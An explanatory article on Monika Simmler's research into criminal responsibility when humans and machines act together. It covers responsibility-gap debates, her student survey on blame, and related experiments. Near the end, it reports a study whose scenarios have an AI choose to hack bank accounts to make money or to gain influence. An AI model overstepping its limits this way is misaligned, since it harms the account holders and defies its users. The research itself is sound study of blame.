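# Monika Simmler on responsibility gaps and responsibility shifts in human–machine interaction

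## What is a responsibility gap, and who says there is one?

Monika Simmler is a professor of criminal law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. She studies who is criminally responsible when a person and a machine act together and someone is harmed. It could be the operator, the company that deployed the machine, its programmers, or nobody. She became associate professor in August 2025, a few months after earning her habilitation (the qualification traditionally expected of professors at German-speaking universities) with a thesis on this subject, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Appointment* (2025). In *Guilty Robots?* (2019), Simmler and Markwalder examined how robots might change the legal concepts of personhood and culpability (personal blameworthiness).

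Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine has helped to cause a harm and it would be unjust to hold any person or organisation responsible for it. In Simmler's survey of 799 students, most respondents blamed someone. She calls this a responsibility shift, because responsibility moves, for example from the user to the software company, without disappearing. Whether that answers the philosophers depends on what "responsible" means. It can refer to whom people blame, whom a court can convict or who deserves blame, and much of the literature does not clearly distinguish these.

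### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who had turned to philosophy, introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. In The Irish Times (2023), John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway who later joined the debate, describes the original publication as "an obscure article in an obscure journal". Nearly everyone in the field now starts from that article.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the way people already divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual tells the user what the device will do, and by describing this the maker hands over control, and responsibility along with it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes the manufacturer has to answer for it, because candles are not supposed to do that. Learning machines,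 Matthias argues, break this arrangement. In steps:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts, could choose freely among alternatives, and so had control over what happened.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine is not fixed by its maker or its user. The machine goes on changing its own rules while it works, in response to surroundings that its maker never saw.
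3. So neither the maker nor the user can predict the machine's behaviour well enough to control it.
4. The machine cannot answer for itself.
5. So nobody can justly take the blame.

Matthias spends most of the article on the second and third steps. He traces the history of programming from code that someone writes line by line, where every error is the programmer's, to neural networks, whose stored knowledge nobody can read directly. He then turns to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, often while already in service. Because the system needs errors to learn, its designer cannot aim to eliminate them all. Statistics do not help much either, since nobody can tell from the fact that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum who should answer for the lift that failed. Matthias offers hardly any argument for the fourth step. He takes the gap to concern the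 human side of the relationship and sets aside the machine's moral standing.

One of Matthias's examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony released in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that can adjust its own gait. It learns by experimenting that galloping saves battery power, and one day, while running around the apartment, it collides with a small child and injures him. Nobody at Sony had programmed it to gallop, and the parents had only switched on a toy. Matthias asks whether either of them is to blame, or whether nobody could have foreseen this development.

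Matthias acknowledges that harm for which nobody is to blame is not new. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries that such cases will multiply, because learning machines are taking over work that simpler machines cannot do, and we cannot realistically give them up.

Matthias's argument has a weakness that he partly acknowledges. In a footnote about a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor, he grants that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but sets this aside as "a different point". Several of his critics have made it their main point. A person who has no control over what a machine does at a given moment may have had full control over the decision to sell it, buy it or switch it on. By 2023 Matthias himself was leaning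 towards this view, at least on remedies. He told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Punishment and compensation

Matthias says early on that he will treat moral and legal responsibility together. For a criminal lawyer this hides the main difficulty. If the parents of the injured child want someone to pay the hospital bill, civil law can provide for that without finding anybody at fault. A legislature can impose strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries its product causes even if it wasn't careless, or it can set up an insurance fund. But when a criminal court convicts someone, it publicly declares that this person did wrong, and Swiss and German law allow it to do so only if the person was culpable. A state that punished an engineer merely because it seemed that someone should be blamed for the child's injury would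 be giving up that principle.

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) starts from this asymmetry. Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill and gaps in punishment are not. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. He cites psychological experiments suggesting that most of us punish people because we think they deserve it, even if we say our aim is deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires, and its makers neither intended the misbehaviour nor were reckless about it. Any remaining blame is spread thinly across a large team. He calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves to be punished.

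Danaher considers people culpable only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Swiss and German law also punish some harms that people cause through ordinary negligence, so fewer cases would fall into his gap under those laws.

A strict believer in retribution could object that this is no gap at all, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher concedes this, but worries that the mismatch itself may tempt people to pick scapegoats, or lead them to lose faith in a legal system that keeps finding no culprit. His argument combines a prediction that people will look for a culprit with a moral claim that those they find will not deserve punishment. A survey can test only the prediction. Danaher has since become less worried, and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are to be welcomed.

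### Too many contributors, or nobody who could have known

A prosecutor can also end up without a defendant because so many people contributed to the harm that no one can sort out who is responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. There were software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Therac-25 was not a learning system, and the difficulty was working out how much of the outcome to blame on each of the many people who had made mistakes.

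Unpredictability creates a different problem. In the robot dog case, we could have a complete list of everyone involved and a full record of what each of them did, and still find nobody who could have foreseen the gallop. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, calls the many-hands problem epistemic, because there are responsible people but we cannot tell who they are or how far each is responsible. It calls the responsibility gap ontological, because in a true gap no responsible person exists.

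The distinction is clear in theory but matters less in court. A court that tries individuals may convict a defendant only if the prosecution has proved that defendant's own fault. Everyone in a many-hands case can therefore be acquitted even though several of them deserved blame, which would leave a gap in legal responsibility but not in moral responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the two problems can be cleanly separated even in morality. They describe an automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems, another company that developed the machine learning, data from thousands of other drivers, and several agencies that set standards and license people. If the car crashes, each party may have a legitimate excuse. They argue that bureaucracies and corporations could produce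 such gaps long before machine learning existed. Learning systems add to the problem because it is hard to see why they behave as they do.

They also think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, which opens when, for example, a crash was avoidable but no individual could have predicted or prevented it. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient what the diagnostic software's result was based on. A public accountability gap opens when officials hand decisions to software from private contractors and citizens cannot find out who decided what. A gap in active responsibility opens when engineers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. Criminal punishment depends on culpability, so Matthias's gap concerns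 Simmler most directly, but a court deciding how much care an engineer owed will also have to consider active responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist for treating the problem as new and intractable. They are equally critical of the opposite camp, the "deflationists". The philosophers Simpson and Müller, for instance, had argued that bridges also sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and that society rightly accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions and the risk was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that nobody has yet settled what counts as a reasonable precaution with a learning system, so the comparison with bridges assumes the answer. This objection seems right, and deciding which precautions are reasonable is also a legal question.

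### Which step fails?

Other critics think the gap is mostly an illusion. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) disputes the idea that machines act outside anyone's control. An automated car pursues goals and follows rules, but people start it, supervise it and update it, so he describes its driving as a collaboration in which humans are the senior partners. He also denies that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. If you choose to use a device that you know is dangerous, and it runs on a randomising algorithm that you cannot predict or control, you can still sensibly be responsible for what it does. These objections cast doubt on the third step of Matthias's argument, and even if that step held, the conclusion would not follow from unpredictability alone.

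Even when we know that some human is responsible, it can be unclear which one, as Nyholm's two opening cases show. When a Google test car hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility. Three months later, a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, and Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their technology.

The 2025 handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, instead disputes Matthias's first step. A driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He has no control at the moment of the accident, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and decided to drive. The chapter concludes that responsibility does not require control over a course of events once it has begun. It keeps the first step's other requirement, knowledge, and accepts that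 present-day machines cannot themselves bear blame. A gap therefore remains possible wherever the consequences were unforeseeable.

Much then depends on how precisely one must foresee them. Nobody could have predicted that the robot dog would start galloping to save its battery, but it was easy to foresee that a robot moving around an apartment might bump into a child. The chapter requires only foresight of the general kind of accident, and on that basis it names the user as the most obvious candidate for punishment. This is less convincing for an ordinary passenger than for the man with epilepsy, who knew of a particular danger in his own case. The passenger may have bought an automated car because she believed it to be safer than her own driving. However, the chapter claims only that such people are legitimate candidates for blame, and adds that punishment need not follow.

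Kiener (2025) rejects outright the conclusion that there is a responsibility gap. On this view, AI does raise a serious difficulty about responsibility, because numerous agents are responsible for the same harm.

Tigard (2021) makes the most sweeping denial in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who look for ways to bridge the gap, because both groups assume that technology has created one. He argues that moral responsibility is a "dynamic and flexible process" that can take in new technology. If so, the conditions in Matthias's first step can change with new technology, and a new machine need not leave everyone unable to meet them.

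In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (February 2025), Oimann and Tollon trace the two sides' failure to persuade each other to a much older disagreement. Some philosophers hold that capacities such as control and knowledge determine whether a person is responsible, and that blame is correct when it reflects this prior fact. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people are responsible because of our practice of holding one another responsible, which includes responses such as resentment and gratitude. Oimann and Tollon neither accept nor reject Matthias's conclusion that the gap exists, but they trace the dispute to his first step, which belongs to the first of these traditions. Among the writers they examined, they found nobody who took the practice-based view and still believed in a gap.

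This affects what surveys about blame can show. On the practice-based view, people's answers are evidence about responsibility itself. A reader who sides with Matthias will take them as evidence about psychology, and perhaps about the scapegoating that Danaher fears. But even on the practice-based view, majority opinion does not settle who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon point out that if most people began to blame small children for what they do, it would be absurd to conclude that the children are responsible. Followers of Strawson therefore usually add that the blame must also be fitting.

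## How does Simmler explain who is blamed when a machine is involved?

Matthias argues that the maker and the user of a learning machine lose control of it together. Simmler's work treats these as two separate losses. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) distinguishes automation from technical autonomy. Automation is the transfer to a machine of all or part of a task that a human used to perform, and it takes control away from the user. Technical autonomy is a machine's independence from the people who operate it and the people who made it, and it takes control away from the maker too.

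Suppose a hospital uses a program that calculates drug doses from body weight with a fixed formula, and a nurse reads the dose off the screen and sets the pump. Then the hospital connects the program to the pump, so that it sets the dose without anyone seeing it first. The process is now far more automated, but the program is still no more autonomous than a pocket calculator. If the formula is wrong and a patient gets an overdose, the nurse no longer has the chance to notice the error that she might have caught when setting the pump by hand. Blame should therefore move to whoever wrote the formula or connected the pump without testing it.

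If the program learns from earlier patients and outside databases but only suggests a dose, it has little automation but a lot of autonomy. The nurse still decides, so she remains an obvious person to blame, although she cannot check how the program arrived at the dose. The programmer is harder to blame than before, because nobody wrote the rule that produced the overdose.

Simmler and Frischknecht divide each scale into five levels. They adapt the automation scale from earlier engineering research. At its lowest level, the machine offers options and a human chooses. At the second level, the machine acts once a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human vetoes, at the fourth it acts and reports afterwards, and at the fifth it acts without reporting to anyone.

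They had to construct the autonomy scale themselves. It depends on four questions:

- Can an observer trace how the system gets from input to output?
- Does the same input always lead to the same output?
- Can the system learn from its experience?
- Can it gather new input, for instance from the internet or from other machines?

A simple calculator is at level one. A level-two system gives the same answer every time, but nobody can fully trace how it weighed the factors. A level-three system involves chance or an outside variable that the programmer could not know in advance. Level-four systems learn, and level-five systems also collect their own data. Self-driving cars are at the top of the automation scale because they need no human intervention, but one may follow fixed rules while another learns and exchanges data with other machines.

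The autonomy scale is unclear about how to classify a common case, a neural network that was trained before sale and has not changed since. Such a network may be opaque and yet give fixed answers, which would put it at level two. But it also uses a machine-learning algorithm, like the system given as an example of level four. Whether a network is still learning matters for blame because a manufacturer can test a finished network for as long as it takes, whereas Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while in use.

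### Where the blame can go

In the encyclopedia entry *Automation*, Simmler (2022) discusses the consequences for criminal law. "Automation means delegating action", she writes, and criminal liability begins with attributing an act to somebody. If a train derails after its driver has handed the braking to an autopilot, the driver can say that he did not cause the derailment. The autopilot cannot be held criminally liable, because criminal law does not recognise machines as offenders. A court therefore has to decide whether the autopilot's failure counts as anyone's act and, if so, whose.

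In Simmler's account, people may blame whoever set the machine in motion, or those who shaped the delegation by programming the system or deciding to use it. If no individual seems to be at fault, they may blame a company, or the legislature may create a new kind of legal person to take the blame. Society may also accept that nobody is punished. Criminal law is meant to be a last resort, so the state may have no reason to prosecute where the threat of paying damages is enough to keep companies careful. Simmler thinks "gap" would then be the wrong word, because it implies that something that ought to be there is missing.

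This last point is partly about terminology, since Matthias would still see a gap there whether or not society minded. The other answers are predictions about whom people will hold responsible. If the public blamed the programmer after every accident, the programmer would sometimes be a scapegoat, which is what Danaher fears.

*Ensuring Accountability for Robots and AI under Criminal Law* (2024), a handbook chapter, gives a reason why the shift might sometimes be deserved. It treats human–machine interaction as distributed agency and considers whether it was legitimate to delegate the task. Those who cede agency to a machine "in bad or unjustified ways" should answer for it. The hospital that connected an untested program to the pump would have delegated badly, even if nobody could have predicted the particular overdose.

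### Could the machine itself be guilty?

Before the survey, Simmler had examined the more radical possibility that people might one day blame the machine. In *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder distinguish four ways in which a robot can be involved in a crime. First, somebody may have deliberately programmed it to do harm, in which case it is an instrument and that person is liable. Second, it may do harm because of faulty programming, and then courts must ask how careful the programmer and the company were. Simmler and Markwalder add that developers could not work if they faced a negligence charge every time something went wrong. Third, the robot may act on a choice that somebody made in advance about a moral dilemma, like a car that runs over one child to save two others. Whoever programmed it that way acted with intent, so courts must ask what defence they have.

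Simmler and Markwalder focus on the remaining case, in which a robot develops behaviour of its own that nobody can trace to a single programming step. They mention social-media bots that defame people and trading algorithms that break financial market rules. They expressly set aside the liability of the manufacturer, the programmer and anyone else behind the robot, and ask only whether the robot itself could be guilty, so their article does not argue that blame shifts to makers or companies. It is useful to the debate because it explains what they think blame is for.

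For Simmler and Markwalder, freedom is a social fact because we can observe that people treat each other as free, and criminal law needs no other kind of freedom. The traditional view is that a person is guilty only if she could have acted otherwise, which would make a robot innocent whatever it did. But Simmler and Markwalder point out that nobody can prove free will in humans either.

They borrow the rest of the theory largely from Günther Jakobs, a German criminal lawyer, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. It distinguishes two ways of reacting to disappointed expectations. If a robot lawnmower runs over your foot, you learn to stand further away. If your neighbour hits you, you may also learn to keep your distance, but you go on insisting that he had no right to do it. The law backs up this insistence. It cannot guarantee that people will obey, but punishing those who don't assures everyone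 else that the rule still holds. In the authors' terms, punishment stabilises norms. To call someone guilty is to say that the breach was his doing, not the result of bad luck or illness, and that society must respond to him.

A "person", on this theory, is anyone or anything of which we have such expectations. It need not be human, and most Western legal systems already convict companies. Simmler and Markwalder do not conclude that a society can declare just anything guilty, because people would have to expect a robot to obey the law and keep expecting it after the robot had broken the law, instead of simply switching it off or avoiding it. They thought that nobody yet saw robots in this way, which ruled out a guilty robot for the time being but not for ever. They cited a British experiment as a sign of possible change, in which participants avoided lying to a humanoid robot so as not to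 hurt its feelings. Respondents in Simmler's later survey rarely blamed the machine, which fits the view that people do not yet see robots as capable of guilt.

The theory also explains why Simmler and Markwalder have little hope for "electronic persons" in criminal law. Weigend recounts in *Forms of Robot Liability* that the European Parliament proposed giving AI devices legal personhood, but the European Commission did not take up the idea in its 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Simmler and Markwalder think it might work in civil law, but that punishment reassures the public only if the public already regards the defendant as a wrongdoer. A legislature could give robots legal personhood once people saw them that way, but a statute could not make people see them that way. If that is right, the electronic person is the least promising of the candidates for blame that Simmler considers.

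### Does a defendant have to understand?

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, defend the traditional position. Drawing on Locke and Kant, they tie responsibility to awareness of one's own past and freedom. They argue that a robot cannot be conscious of its freedom, see itself as having a past and a future, or understand what it means to have rights and obligations or to be punished as retribution. They were describing the machines of 2016 and accepted that lawyers might have to reconsider if robots acquired self-reflection and something like a conscience. Language models can now discuss rights and duties at length, so the objection depends on whether they have any understanding or awareness of what they say.

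Simmler and Markwalder reply that consciousness and reflection are also things that people attribute to one another. They argue that many countries fine companies even though a company cannot feel a fine. Criminologists still disagree about whether punishment deters the individual offender, and the existing system would be paralysed if punishment made sense only where it had a proven effect on him. In their view, the force of punishment is mainly symbolic. They add that future robots might earn money and so be able to lose it, or that a court might order that a robot be reprogrammed.

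The part about consciousness seems too quick. Courts acquit people who were too ill to understand what they were doing, and they ask psychiatrists to assess whether they were. A psychiatrist can get this wrong, which is hard to explain if there is no fact beyond the attribution. Simmler and Markwalder would say that individual capacities count only as far as others can recognise them, and that an illness allows society to explain the breach without blaming anyone. This may describe how courts work, but a defendant whose illness nobody noticed would still have a legitimate complaint.

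Weigend, who co-wrote the 2016 article, later called theirs "probably the most sophisticated argument to date" for the criminal responsibility of robots. He accepts that a prediction about future attitudes is hard to disprove, but he rejects the comparison with companies. Companies can make decisions through their governing bodies, compensate victims and, through their managers, be deterred from offending again. Robots can do none of this, although engineers can reprogram them. This is a good objection to the argument about fines, because a company, though it has no feelings, has directors who know what the fine was for. Weigend also wonders why people would still speak of criminal sanctions in a purely functional system, since the term relies on censure and moral blame, which belong to dealings between humans.

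Some evidence suggests that the public is more willing than lawyers to punish robots. Weigend cites a study in which a fairly large share of people supported punishing them, even though many knew that this could not achieve the usual purposes of punishment. This evidence is awkward for Simmler and Markwalder's theory. It shows that people wish to blame the machine, but symbolic punishment will do little to reassure people who do not believe in it.

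Another difficulty is circularity. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of a book on AI and criminal law, repeats the standard objection that functional theories of guilt confuse cause and effect. The public feels a need to punish only when it already takes the offender to be capable of guilt, so that need cannot be what makes the offender guilty. Simmler and Markwalder partly avoid this by requiring that people first recognise the robot as a person. The remaining circularity is harmless in a sociological account, much as money has value because people accept it. But social recognition isn't enough to justify punishing anyone, since a society could be mistaken in treating robots as wrongdoers.

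The authors separate the sociological claim that criminal law serves a function from the claim that legal doctrine should follow that function. They also report Jakobs's view that the limits of guilt depend on what is needed to maintain trust in the law, not on the opinion of "good citizens". So even someone who accepts the whole theory could not use a survey to determine whom the courts should convict.

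### What Simmler and others propose

Simmler and Markwalder see three directions for criminal law theory. The first is to keep free will as the basis of guilt and reserve personhood for humans. No robot will then ever be guilty, and courts will have to concentrate on its programmer or operator. They criticise this traditional view throughout, although it leads most directly to a responsibility shift towards the people behind the machine. The second, which they consider the most realistic, is to keep applying guilt functionally, as they believe courts already do. This leaves open the possibility of a guilty robot. The third is to give up the traditional accusation of blameworthiness, as the German criminal lawyer Tatjana Hörnle has proposed, and look for something else that upholds the law without punishing people regardless of fault. They consider this the hardest option but the most promising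 in the long run.

A few writers have since argued for sanctions against machines. In her 2025 dissertation *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Criminal law for machines"), Lisa Möllenbeck starts from the difficulty of proving negligence when nobody could foresee what a learning system would do. She finds a retribution gap and a human need to punish AI. In *Lisa Möllenbeck*, a review of the book, Schiemann (2026) doubts that people have this need. Möllenbeck thinks that AI systems are still too different from humans to be criminally responsible under existing law, and that influencing the offender's own future conduct is the only usual purpose of punishment that can apply to them. She proposes that the state should reprogram the machine, or oblige its maker to do so, as a disciplinary measure rather than a punishment. Schiemann objects that disciplinary law exists to protect institutions from breaches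 of duty by their own members, and that a machine is not a member of such an institution.

Lasse Ferdinand Quarck, whose book Spilgies reviews, goes further and wants criminal liability for "strong" AI, meaning systems with human-like abilities, which he expects to be decades away. Spilgies points out that Quarck treats such systems as unpredictable when he argues that they can be guilty, but as programmable when he explains how to punish them. Quarck, too, sets out to justify punishing machines but ends up doubting whether a sanction against an AI would really be a criminal punishment, and suggests other measures that are closer to compulsory repair.

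Spilgies lists Simmler's 2025 monograph, *Strafrechtliche Verantwortung beim Zusammenwirken von Mensch und Maschine* ("Criminal responsibility when humans and machines act together"), among the majority of works that reject criminal responsibility for AI itself, both under present law and as a reform. This position is compatible with *Guilty Robots?*, in which she and Markwalder predicted that society might come to blame robots but did not call on legislators to start punishing them.

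## What did Simmler's survey of 799 students find?

In December 2018, Simmler surveyed students during lectures at a Swiss university, and 799 completed her paper questionnaire. She published the results online in 2023. Each student read four short descriptions of incidents and ticked everyone they thought was criminally responsible, or a box marked "nobody". The options were the user (the person acting in the situation or operating the system), the implementer (the company or institution that had decided to use the system), the programmer, the software company and the machine itself, and some cases included others.

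In the first case, a train derails, killing five people and injuring fifteen. In the second, a badly parked car blocks a fire exit and delays the firefighters, causing more damage and two injuries. In the third, a hospital emergency room misjudges how urgently a pregnant woman needs treatment, and she dies. In the fourth, a telecom company's customer-service chat insults a customer. Nobody in any of these cases means to cause harm.

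The study was a factorial survey, an experiment in which respondents judge short case descriptions whose details the researcher varies systematically. Simmler varied what the machine did, and wrote each case at four levels. The train case runs like this:

1. No machine is involved. The driver is inattentive and causes the derailment.
2. An autopilot reacts wrongly to the way a switch on the track is set. The driver should be monitoring it and could step in, but does not do so in time.
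3. The autopilot reacts wrongly to the switch because somebody programmed it incorrectly. The driver has no way to intervene.
4. The driver again has no way to intervene, but now the autopilot is a learning system that has developed further using data it collected itself.

The other cases follow the same pattern. In the parking case, for example, an app either recommends the bad spot or parks the car there itself.

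Simmler divided the students into four groups of about 200. Each group judged all four cases, each case at a different level, so every student saw each case and each level once. The same four cases appeared at every level, so a difference between two levels can't be due merely to one having more shocking accidents.

The survey combines the two scales of Simmler's taxonomy into a single scale with learning only at the top, so the students never judged a learning system that merely gives advice. The results can therefore show what learning adds only once the user has lost control.

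### Where the blame went

Adding a machine at first spread the blame more widely. With no machine involved, 71.7 per cent of respondents named exactly one responsible agent, compared with 44.7 per cent with a supporting machine. The average number of agents named rose from 1.12 at Level 1 to 1.63 at Level 2, then fell to 1.48 at Level 3 and 1.41 at Level 4.

| Who was responsible? | Share of respondents |
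|---|---|
| User | 80.5% at Level 2, 26.8% at Level 3 |
| Implementer | 22.1% at Level 1, 40.9% at Level 4 |
| Programmer | 23.0% at Level 3, 14.4% at Level 4 |
| Software company | 48.4% at Level 3, 43.7% at Level 4 |
| Machine | 7.2% at Level 3, its highest |
| Nobody | 6.2% at Level 2, 10.1% at Level 3, 12.2% at Level 4 |

At Level 2, the students still blamed the user but also blamed others. Simmler describes this as responsibility accumulating or becoming diffuse. A clear responsibility shift appears only between Levels 2 and 3, when the user loses the ability to intervene.

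Even there, the user lost about 54 mentions per 100 respondents between the two levels, while everyone else together gained only about 39. Total blame may not have fallen, though, because students ticked parties without indicating how much blame each deserved. Someone who ticked only the software company may have wanted to punish it severely. Simmler did not ask about the kind or severity of punishment, so her data show whom students chose but not how much they blamed them in total.

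Respondents often blamed organisations. At Level 4 of the train case, 72.9 per cent named at least one company or institution. But few held the implementer solely responsible, with only 7.9 per cent doing so at Level 1 and about 16 per cent at Levels 3 and 4.

About a quarter of the students still blamed the user at Level 3, although they had just read that the user no longer had direct control. They answered by ticking boxes and so gave no reasons, but some may have thought that the driver should not have relied on the autopilot in the first place. Matthias's critics make the same argument about the decision to switch a machine on.

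### Four hypotheses, one clear failure

Simmler's first hypothesis was that nobody would hold the machine criminally responsible. Strictly speaking, it failed, since between 1 and 12.4 per cent of respondents did, depending on the case and level. But at most 4.1 per cent blamed the machine alone, and Simmler calls the deviation negligible. She expected little blame for machines even though Lima and colleagues reported in 2021 that people feel some urge to punish them. That research appeared more than two years after the students filled in the questionnaire, so it is hard to know how far Simmler had settled her hypotheses before the survey.

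Simmler considers her second hypothesis, that users would receive less blame as automation increased, consistently confirmed, which is a little generous. She reports that a supporting machine did not relieve the user of responsibility at all, and that blame for the user rose slightly at Level 4. The results look more like a single large drop in blame at the point where the user can no longer intervene.

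The survey supported the third hypothesis, that responsibility would shift to the people and companies in charge of developing and implementing the technology. It did not support the fourth, that a learning machine would intensify all these effects. At Level 4, the programmer and the software company received less blame than at Level 3, while the implementer and the user received slightly more. The machine did not receive significantly more blame when it could learn.

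Simmler suggests that learning machines confused the respondents and made their choices more arbitrary, and allows that the task may have overwhelmed them. The percentages don't establish either explanation. If the students had chosen at random, blame would probably have spread evenly across the candidates, but the programmer lost more than a third of his mentions while the implementer gained some. A simpler reading is that many students thought a programmer has less control over a system that keeps learning, and that a company takes a risk by using one. Simmler explains the individual figures in much the same way.

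### Did the learning machines leave a gap?

The students blamed the makers less when the machine could learn, which is a part of this pattern that Matthias would have predicted. The share who answered "nobody" was also highest at Level 4, at 12.2 per cent.

The rise from 10.1 to 12.2 per cent is too small to support him, however. With about 795 answers at each level, treated as separate samples, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 18 times in 100 if learning had no effect. The programmer's fall from 23.0 to 14.4 per cent is much too large for chance. The software company's fall is borderline, at about 6 in 100. These calculations are rough because the same students answered at both levels, so a test that matched each student's answers would be more exact.

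The rise from 6.2 per cent at Level 2 is statistically significant, but Level 2 makes the rise look larger because the user there has plainly failed to supervise. Level 1 is a better comparison, since no machine is involved, and between 6.2 and 10.1 per cent of students blamed nobody there. A learning machine therefore added at most six percentage points. Students were also most likely to blame nobody in the chatbot case, and some may have thought that an insult in a chat window is not a matter for the criminal courts. That would be a judgement about insults and would leave no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

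A more serious problem is the wording of the train case. At Level 3 the students read that the autopilot had been "incorrectly programmed". People who are told that somebody made a programming error are likely to hold the programmer or the programmer's employer responsible. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found across three studies that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The students may likewise have been responding to the error more than to the automation.

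Simmler writes in her summary that "the same applies" at Level 4, except that the autopilot learns. If "the same" includes the programming error from Level 3, then even the most advanced train case involves an identifiable human mistake, and Matthias never claimed that there would be a gap in such a case. If it does not, Levels 3 and 4 differ in two ways, and the programmer may have received less blame at Level 4 because nobody had programmed anything wrongly. Her summaries of the other three cases mention no such error, and she writes that respondents held people responsible without any obvious mistake, so the wording of the train case probably does not explain the whole shift. But the best test of Matthias's argument would have been a learning train whose makers had taken every reasonable precaution, and the survey does not clearly include one.

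Even if most students had blamed the software company in such a case, this would have confirmed only Danaher's prediction that people look for a culprit. Simmler says only that there is no responsibility gap "according to this study's participants", and warns that they may be blaming people who did nothing blameworthy.

Simmler acknowledges other limits too. Her respondents were 20 years old on average, nearly half studied business, and she does not claim that they represent the population. The cases were simpler than real ones. Laypeople may not distinguish clearly between civil and criminal liability, so a student who ticked "software company" may have meant only that it should pay damages. Nearly a third of the students had attended a criminal law course. They were somewhat more likely to blame the user at most levels and less likely to blame the machine at Levels 2 and 4, which suggests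 that professional judges would also answer differently. The students answered four years before ChatGPT was released, and Simmler notes that attitudes may have changed.

### Control matters more than learning

Newer experiments support her main result, the sharp change when the user loses control. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, comes closest to her hospital case. Its two experiments, with 780 participants in total, used a scenario in which an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, the hospital's IT staff, who had designed it, and the hospital's board, which had commissioned it. The ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to approve each decision or was merely able to intervene. When she was out of the loop entirely, the ratings for all three human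 parties changed significantly, and hers changed most. The ratings for the AI stayed about the same throughout.

The second experiment varied whether the system had been properly designed for human control, meaning that it responded to the considerations that matter to the people in charge and that at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When these conditions were not met, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, though the effects were fairly small, and they did not hold the nurse less responsible. Blame accumulated in much the same way at Simmler's Level 2.

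That level also resembles semi-automated driving, where human and machine share the task. In 2019 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* described a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which both the driver and the car had made mistakes, and they blamed the driver more than the car.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a similar threshold in a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Between 52 and 56 people from Britain and the United States judged each version, rating blame from 0 to 100. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked it only to make money and the AI chose to do so by hacking, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. In a third version the AI also set the goal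 itself, because it wanted influence, and the scores hardly changed. Giving the AI more independence thus made little difference once it was already choosing the means, which resembles the failure of Simmler's fourth hypothesis, although that hypothesis concerned learning rather than choosing goals.

### Blaming the machine after all

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI heavily, whereas Simmler's students hardly ever did. One possible reason is that the students had someone better to blame, namely the maker. But in a later experiment with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. Participants then blamed the user less, while their ratings of the AI remained largely the same. (This developer, like whoever programmed Simmler's train, had done something wrong, so the experiment does not show what people think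 of a careful one.)

The form of the question probably matters more. Simmler's respondents could blame the machine only by ticking a box to say that it was a criminal offender, which is a much stranger thing to do than giving it 50 points out of 100 for blame. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, also used a rating scale, and their results lean the same way. They asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an air force pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human in half of the stories and an autonomous AI in the other half. On average, people rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, though well below the human pilot's. They also held the commander more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. Averaged over pilot and commander, responsibility was about the same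 in both versions.

Unlike Simmler's ticks, these ratings measure amounts of responsibility, and they suggest that replacing the human pilot redistributed responsibility without reducing the total. But participants assigned part of it to the machine, which Kneer and Christen think makes no sense. They conclude that people's wish to hold someone responsible is strong enough to make Danaher's retribution gap a real danger.

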